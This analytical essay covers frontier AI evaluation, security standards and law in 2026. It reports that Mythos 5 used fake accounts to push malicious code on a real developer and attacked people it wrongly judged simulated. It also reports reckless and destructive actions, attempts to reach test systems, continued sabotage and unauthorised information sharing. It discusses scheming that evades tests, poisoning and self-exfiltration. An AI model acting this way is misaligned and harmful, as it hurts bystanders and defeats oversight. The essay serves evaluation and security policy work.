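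That calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones. When AISI tested whether Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research, neither model attempted it spontaneously. AISI called this encouraging but did not conclude that they never would, because the test covered a limited number of scenarios and the models might have recognised it. The same study found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6, so a system card that quoted only the first result would be accurate but rather misleading.

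Capability tests have a different weakness in that their tasks can be too easy. In June, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. Doing so would have required more hard tasks, which take time to build. When the tasks are too easy, evaluators must rely on other evidence, much of which only the developer can provide.

Outsiders also have trouble reproducing the developer's results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depend on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. It adds that this is common in the industry, and that Anthropic discloses more about some matters than OpenAI and Google do.

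Passing a red-team evaluation is therefore decent evidence against frequent, obvious failures under conditions like those of the test, but weak evidence about rare failures, abilities beyond those the hardest task requires, and how the model behaves when its inputs suggest that nobody is checking. The result also depends on whether the testers thought to look for the right problems, as in blind searches for planted objectives.

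### The test that harmed outsiders

The AISI hacking test in which Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations took place in July 2026, about a month after the model's release. But it used the same kind of set-up as a pre-release capability test. The public version's safeguards were off, and the model had internet access to match a real attacker's tools.

In the most serious case, the model tried to compromise software maintained by people outside the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve harmful code.

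AISI had set out to measure ability but ended up with evidence about behaviour. That evidence is unusually good because the situation was real, but nobody can responsibly repeat the original test, so AISI's researchers had to rely on simulated copies. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in these simulations the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers did similar things.

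People usually worry that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. Here, stated suspicion went along with worse behaviour, since harming a simulated person seems to matter less. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. That seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones is dangerous whether or not it means well.

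The June system card had reported some signs of this tendency, including that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions crossed a line. But Anthropic rated alignment risk as very low. By September, it had raised the rating to low, citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures about hacking tests. Anthropic had found the right kind of fault before release but apparently underestimated what it could lead to.

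Sample size also mattered. AISI saw the problem in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, a tester who made only five runs would have had about a 31% chance of missing it.

In an earlier, smaller incident at AISI, a model given a test that was accidentally impossible to solve ran code on an outside service while trying to reach the institute's own test systems. AISI said the incident set off a security alert but did no damage and leaked no information.

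After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding monitoring during tests and rethinking their design, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with these changes. They make the tests safer but somewhat less realistic, which may lead testers to underestimate what an attacker with the model could do. The loss of realism is worth accepting because bystanders have not agreed to take part in an experiment, and testers can recover some of it by building better copies of the outside world.

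Newer models have behaved better in the replications, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause is improved training or awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum. The same doubt applies to the fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox test. Testing only the finished model may not show which explanation is right.

### Apollo's case for examining the training run

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argues in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) that outsiders should examine the post-training that led to a model. They would look at the model's intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and rewards it learned from, and how the developer reacted to warning signs.

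The argument concerns scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend while hiding its intentions or abilities. It starts from the claim that a scheming model can pass every test of its final checkpoint only if it times its behavior well enough to do nothing glaring while people can still stop it, and its reasoning is too obscure for people to work out how it would act in other circumstances. If either condition fails, testers can find good evidence of scheming.

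This claim is plausible, and the findings on awareness and monitoring suggest both conditions are becoming easier to meet. But the findings don't show that any model schemes, and Apollo itself says nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in the wild.

The argument depends mostly on the next premise, that scheming is substantially easier to detect during training than afterwards. A tendency to scheme might appear in the middle of a run, when the model still writes about it openly, and later training might then teach the model to stop mentioning it. Apollo is "very uncertain" about this but considers it likely. If scheming were hidden from the start, examining the run would help no more than examining the final model.

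Some indirect evidence supports this. Anthropic's June card reports that Mythos 5's awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in settings that resembled real use, so testing only in those settings would have revealed less of it. OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face incident likewise found that agents had learned to share information without permission during training. Neither behavior is scheming, but the training record was a better source of evidence about both than the finished product. AISI has also come to think that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026).

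Apollo argues that the industry should establish the practice now, even if the premise is only plausible. Finally, it argues that outsiders should do the work. Developers study their runs under time pressure, mainly to fix problems that affect the product, and have little commercial reason to look for faults that customers won't notice. When they do look, they can't publish the evidence, so others have little reason to believe them. An outside group could also build expertise across several companies.

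Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment, which ask for different things from the developer.

- In a checkpoint evaluation, the outsider tests intermediate versions of the model. The developer can run a fixed set of tests itself and return the results, or let the evaluator query the checkpoints directly and follow up on anything odd.
- In a data inspection, the outsider examines the examples, tasks, rewards and recorded attempts. This can show whether training actually rewarded the bad behaviour, and whether the cause was one faulty dataset or a pressure spread over hundreds of tasks.
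- In a process review, the developer shares a log of what it noticed during the run and what it did in response.

The process review may be the most original proposal. If a developer sees alarming reasoning and adds training examples with nicer-looking reasoning, that repair may be sensible. But after 20 such repairs, the developer has in effect selected for a model whose reasoning looks nice, and evaluators will find that reasoning reassuring in the final tests. Only the log would show how much selection had taken place, although Apollo admits that nobody knows how much is too much.

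The first objection is that these assessments would be expensive and cause delays. Apollo replies that they can run alongside training, whereas tests of the final model delay its release. This addresses the delay better than the expense, because running a set of tests on 20 checkpoints takes about 20 times as much computing as running it once, and somebody has to read the results. Apollo also acknowledges that the assessments would give developers little help with debugging, because developers already understand the problems they care about better than any outsider.

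The harder objection is that evaluators with deep access could leak the developer's secrets. Apollo would let them study bulky material, such as training data, on the developer's machines, with limits on how much data can leave. These limits don't protect a method that can be described in a few sentences, so Apollo relies on confidentiality agreements for methods. It suggests starting with old training runs, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Developers could also run the evaluators' grading prompts and return only the scores, though evaluators would almost certainly need to see some raw data to refine the prompts. These are sensible ways to begin, but each evaluator with deep access still adds to the number of people a rival might recruit.

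Apollo intends to do such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. An evaluator that needs a company's permission for access also has a reason to stay on good terms with it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose several ways to protect auditors' independence: disclosure of financial ties, standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditor and company, and payment that doesn't make the auditor depend on the company it audits.

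There is also a circular problem, which Apollo acknowledges. Developers won't give deep access to people who lack a proven method, but people need that access to prove one. The first step, in which the developer runs fixed tests on its own checkpoints, would take little effort and would provide evidence on the central premise that intermediate checkpoints reveal things the final one conceals. If they don't, there would be much less reason to open up the training data.

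### Evaluators inside the company

By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both given outside evaluators more access. Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff; other evaluators on narrower terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
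| Access | Similar to an employee's for the METR staff, less for the others | Set by the scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | No company veto over METR's reports; more limited rights for the others | Each organisation publishes independently |
| Company's powers | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic gives one organisation deeper access, while OpenAI works with more organisations. Deeper access helps with problems that nobody anticipated, because someone with an employee's access can follow a lead that the original agreement didn't mention. Using several evaluators makes it less likely that one group's blind spots or loyalties decide the outcome. But if each evaluator has a separate scope, nobody may be responsible for checking for a fault that falls between two scopes.

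The power to delay a report deserves as much attention as the power to redact it, because a report that appears a month after a release can inform the public but can't affect the decision to release. OpenAI can only request a delay, not impose one, but an evaluator that hopes to keep its access may find the request hard to refuse. Redactions do less harm if the evaluator can say how much is missing and whether it affects the conclusion.

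Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. This is slightly generous, because bank examiners are there by law and have a regulator behind them, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and place the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest. The new arrangements seem to be moving towards the second level, which requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the whole organisation. The fourth level, which is not yet feasible, is the only one at which an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about something important.

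METR's work on Anthropic shows how access can affect an evaluation. METR had limited access for its September observations on Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic could edit the summary. METR had much more internal information for its later independent assessment, and it refers readers there for a broader view of how far AI is automating research at the company.

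## How much security to require: standards, laws and costs

People who rate a developer's security from outside have had much less information than an evaluator in its offices, who can follow up a worrying lead about a model. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale, the level that should stop criminals and insiders but not leading state groups. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said RAND had made them without access to its internal systems.

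Reviewers who can't see a company's systems will miss weaknesses as well as defences, so their rating could be too high or too low. Anthropic's own risk report from August points to a similar rating. According to Faisal, the report says the company's safeguards don't cover sophisticated insiders or states that combine previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer can yet stop them. RAND expects a company at level 3 to deal with insiders, so Anthropic may be slightly short of that level by its own account. In an earlier estimate from 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, put frontier companies broadly at level 3. It also described a breach in April, when an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access meant for a contractor.

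RAND's scale measures protection against theft. RAND deliberately left out tampering, though some press coverage, including Faisal's, described the scale as covering both. Nobody has published a comparable rating of how well either company could keep someone from altering a model.

Both companies have taken steps that make it harder to plant or recruit an employee. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divides its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces" (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community to monitor its own staff, and has warned investors that people using false identities had applied for its jobs. These steps do little to secure the buildings and chips, which take longest to change.

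### Planning for the most capable states

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to work out what the top level of RAND's scale would require in practice. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's existing spying infrastructure. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the draft but may not endorse all of it.

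The draft adds requirements to ten families of controls in NIST's standard security catalogue. It centres on "weight enclaves", isolated systems that hold the most sensitive models. Only tested and signed code may run there, and nobody may program interactively. Hardware limits how much data can leave. The enclaves are part of a larger network with no outside connections, where researchers and AI agents can run experiments more freely.

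The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to, so the first draft concentrates on measures that take years to arrange. The rooms need continuous barriers in the walls, floor and ceiling, shielding against stray radio signals, and entrances with two sets of interlocking doors. Shielding is much easier to install in a new data centre than in one already full of running machines.

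Chips take even longer to change. The draft calls for accelerators that protect a model even if an attacker controls the server around them. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor for some of this protection, and that manufacturers' security promises exclude physical attacks. A developer that wants a different design has to ask while the manufacturer is still planning the chip, years before a dangerous model is nearly finished.

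Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and any transfer too large for the outbound limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Together, these rules might prevent developers from splitting a training run between sites, which is a common practice. Microsoft, for example, is connecting distant data centres with dedicated fibre so that it can train models across them. Suppose a run split between two sites takes 100,000 steps over 100 days and normally combines the sites' results at every step. If couriers carried the results once a day, the sites would combine them only 100 times. Thiergart and colleagues suggest daily exchange for reinforcement learning, but they call it speculative and list the whole matter as an open question.

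The draft covers tampering much better than RAND's original scale did. It lists integrity among its aims and treats training data as an asset that somebody might poison. All outside data must stay in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, and people review what the screening flags. But Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so screening cannot yet reliably catch the data they poison.

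Another gap is that developers choose building requirements partly according to whether they want protection from theft alone or from sabotage too, so a company could build for theft and later find the rooms inadequate. The draft also counts misaligned models as insider threats but leaves measures specific to them to a future version. Many defences against people also help against models. For example, an enclave that keeps a spy from removing weights also hinders a model from copying itself out.

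### NIST's draft for AI data centres

The American government's contribution is broader but much less demanding. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that NIST published in July 2026, compares AI data centres with the supercomputers for which NIST had already written guidance. It is voluntary and identifies threats and possible solutions, but it sets no levels or numerical limits. Public comments closed on 25 September.

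The draft discusses tampering at length, including poisoned datasets, corrupted models from outside suppliers, malicious firmware, and defective chips that silently return wrong answers. It also warns that when customers share hardware, one may be able to read what the last left in a chip's memory if the operator doesn't clear it between jobs. Researchers have shown that interfering with a graphics chip's memory can badly reduce a model's accuracy. Guo and Tomlinson class AI agents as insiders because they act on their own inside the system.

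Most of the proposed remedies are familiar: continuous checks on every user and program, confidential computing, detailed logs, and human approval before a model is used. The draft also suggests, more ambitiously, that operators should be able to trace data from its arrival to its influence on the weights. Developers can record which run used a document, but measuring how that document affected the finished model is a research problem, and the draft does not explain how an operator would do it.

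The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling, supply chain and staff to related work, although it lists several threats that come through them. Guo and Tomlinson say that there are still no established standards specifically for AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation looked for gaps in existing security standards. It considered only the simplest case, a data centre with one owner and one tenant, used only to train frontier models, because each additional kind of hardware, ownership or use multiplies the problems.

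A company could follow the NIST draft closely and still be well short of level 5. The draft will probably be most useful as a basis for later rules, since regulators can't easily require a practice that nobody has described.

### What the law requires

Neither document is binding. Three laws do create duties for frontier developers, though only one of them sets a standard for the security itself.

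| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^25 training operations, above which the law presumes systemic risk | 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Close to California's |
| Security duty | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | A similar published framework |
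| Start | Duty from August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity but doesn't define "adequate". The recital that explains it mentions leaks, theft, unauthorised access and cyberattacks. The accompanying Code of Practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply, is more specific. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers they expect. The Code's measures include encrypting unreleased weights, screening staff who could reach them, keeping models from copying themselves out, and checking training data for signs of tampering.

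The Code covers theft, tampering and containment, but it sets no numbered security level. A company at RAND's level 3 could argue that it meets the Code by stopping criminals and insiders. The Commission could reply that a company that hires former intelligence officers to deal with foreign spies plainly expects states to attack, and it is still unclear which reading would prevail.

It is also unclear whether the Act applies while a model is being trained. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, but the Code expects protection throughout a model's life. A company that sells the finished model will find it hard to argue that security during training was irrelevant, since weights stolen then are just as useful to the thief. That argument is stronger for a model the company never meant to release, such as the one behind most of the Hugging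 Face intrusion.

SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. This covers tampering with weights as well as stealing them, but not poisoned data or altered reward code unless the developer chooses to include them. The state can fine a developer for breaking its published promises but not for promising too little, so a framework that openly excludes attacks by foreign states may still comply.

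California's reporting rule has an even larger gap. Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If somebody stole a frontier model, or gave it a backdoor that nobody had yet triggered, that part of the law would not require the developer to report it. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a legislative proposal from June, would remove this condition. It counts the theft of weights as an incident in its own right, along with any unauthorised, deliberate and malicious change to them. This would be a considerable improvement and would hardly hinder research. The proposal could still fail to cover a change ordered by an executive, who would presumably claim to have authorised it.

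New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. For now, the EU can penalise developers for weak security, while California can penalise them for breaking their own commitments or failing to report.

The size of the fines matters too. RAND's level 3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people. If each costs $400,000 a year, that is $9.6 million a year, nearly ten times California's largest fine for one violation. A European fine of 3% on a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. A developer that compared only fines and salaries would take Europe's vague duty more seriously than California's precise one, if it expected the Commission to use its powers.

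### Slowing down until the defences exist

Some people think developers should hold back their models until they can protect them. The best argument for this is that strong security may come too late. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, without a change of course, level 5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research. By then, more of a model's value will come from doing research inside the company, so a rival state will have more reason to steal or sabotage it. Nobody can recall a stolen model, and secure buildings take years to build, but a company can stop a training run in an afternoon, as OpenAI did twice in 2026.

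Anthropic accepts much of this. It wrote in its assessment of the hacking tests that reached real systems that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities, and gave this as one reason for supporting a coordinated and verifiable slowdown. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called support for a slowdown a rare moment of agreement between the major developers, though they still faced other pressures to speed up.

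Developments since then have been mixed. In November, a group reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). A month later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) appeared alongside news that Anthropic had postponed its next frontier pretraining run until at least January 2027. A delay of weeks gives engineers time to repair a faulty network, but not to build a shielded data centre or design a chip.

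The usual objection to pausing alone is that rivals would catch up, and some of them may be less careful. The developer's existing weights would also stay on its servers, as attractive to thieves as before. Coordination would address the first problem, but participants would have to check that nobody was training in secret or exceeding an agreed limit, and the methods for doing so are still mostly untested on frontier runs.

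In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues for "controlled acceleration" because hospitals, utilities, software firms and local governments need advanced AI to defend themselves, and it opposes confining hacking abilities to a few selected organisations. This is a good argument for letting many defenders use a model, but customers can do so without holding a copy of its weights, so it is a poor argument against guarding them. If anything, a powerful hacking model that thousands of defenders rely on needs better protection, because a thief could run it without the safeguards.

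### Whether government should supply the protection

A private company facing a thousand state-backed experts is badly outmatched. It can't investigate job applicants the way an intelligence agency can, and it doesn't see classified warnings. Thiergart and colleagues describe their vetting scheme as the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearances, and leave open whether that is enough. They also note that some encryption devices and trusted chip suppliers are normally available only to the government and its contractors.

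Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialised expertise with developers. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA, puts more of the burden on the companies. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that she told the Financial Times they could do much more than they do now and "should frankly be required to". The two proposals are complementary, because developers can reduce the number of copies of their weights without a security clearance, but only a government can tell them what a foreign intelligence service is planning.

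The main objection is that officials who guard a model may also gain access to it, and each one is another insider whom somebody could bribe or deceive. A government might also want the model to favour its own interests, and agencies with wide access to training would be well placed to arrange that. Secrecy rules could then keep the company's staff from telling anyone.

This is a stronger objection to government control of training than to government help. An agency can warn a company about a spy, supply an encryption device or test a building without being able to edit the reward code. The SL5 draft's rule that two people must approve sensitive operations offers some protection if the government and the company each supply one of them, but would offer much less if both worked for the same agency.

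### What heavy security costs

Developers may feel the burden of security every day without seeing the thefts it prevents. Rosen says that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting what employees can reach, and Mehta adds that this could slow the development of models. The SL5 draft's ban on interactive programming would be a real loss for researchers who normally test an idea by typing a few lines of code and checking the result.

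There is little evidence on how much level 4 or level 5 security would cost. Researchers have measured the overhead of single controls, such as exactly reproducible arithmetic, but nobody has published figures on how a full regime at either level would affect a frontier developer's progress. The SL5 draft does not include a budget.

A simple calculation shows why the missing number matters. Suppose that strict security slows research by 10% over two years, which costs the developer about 2.4 months, and that a theft would wipe out a six-month lead. If the lead is all that counts, the security pays for itself only if it cuts the chance of theft by more than 40 percentage points:

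2.4 ÷ 6 = 0.4

With a 3% slowdown, the developer would lose about three weeks, and a cut of 12 points would be enough. These figures are invented, but the disagreement is largely about which is closer to the truth. The calculation also favours critics of heavy security, because it leaves out the harm a thief could do to everyone else. A company deciding for itself has reason to ignore much of that harm, which is the usual argument for regulation.

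To limit the slowdown, the SL5 design applies its strictest rules only where the weights are. Inside the larger isolated network, models can write and run experimental code in confined environments without full human review. Most researchers would still lose their internet connection, and some would have to wait for others to test and sign their code.

Preparing early also spreads the cost. A developer can build the rooms and order the chips now, while working under lighter rules until a model needs the full set. It risks paying for shielding it never needs, and six months is a long time to wait for the switch to the full rules. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026, so a company might have to decide to switch before it had trained the model that required it. Preparation still looks like the best value, because a developer that skips it can't make up the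 lost years later.

### Secrecy and outside checks

Tight security could also protect a developer from scrutiny. If only a few vetted employees can see the weights, data and training methods, outsiders will struggle to find a secret loyalty or a badly designed reward. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. Some of these redactions are sensible, but readers can't tell whether a given one protects the model or the company's reputation.

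Anthropic's August risk report shows the benefit of disclosing weaknesses instead of treating them all as secrets. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers that led Anthropic to revise one of its risk ratings for chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) found some of the revelations alarming but welcomed the report, partly because Anthropic didn't have to reveal so much.

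Defenders of strict security answer that auditors can work inside the secure area. The SL5 draft provides for interpretability research within weight enclaves and allows escorted visitors into the secured rooms. Anthropic and OpenAI have already given some outside evaluators deeper access. An auditor doesn't need to take the weights out of the secure area, and can usually publish a conclusion without revealing the method that a spy would want.

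This mostly answers the objection, but the developer still decides who gets in. Under the SL5 draft, the developer's security chief or site manager approves the secure facility, and the developer runs the vetting. The developer could turn away a critical auditor on security grounds that nobody else was allowed to examine. The EU's AI Act partly remedies this by letting the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. For the Commission to use this power on a level 5 training run, someone other than the developer would have to vet those experts well before they were needed.
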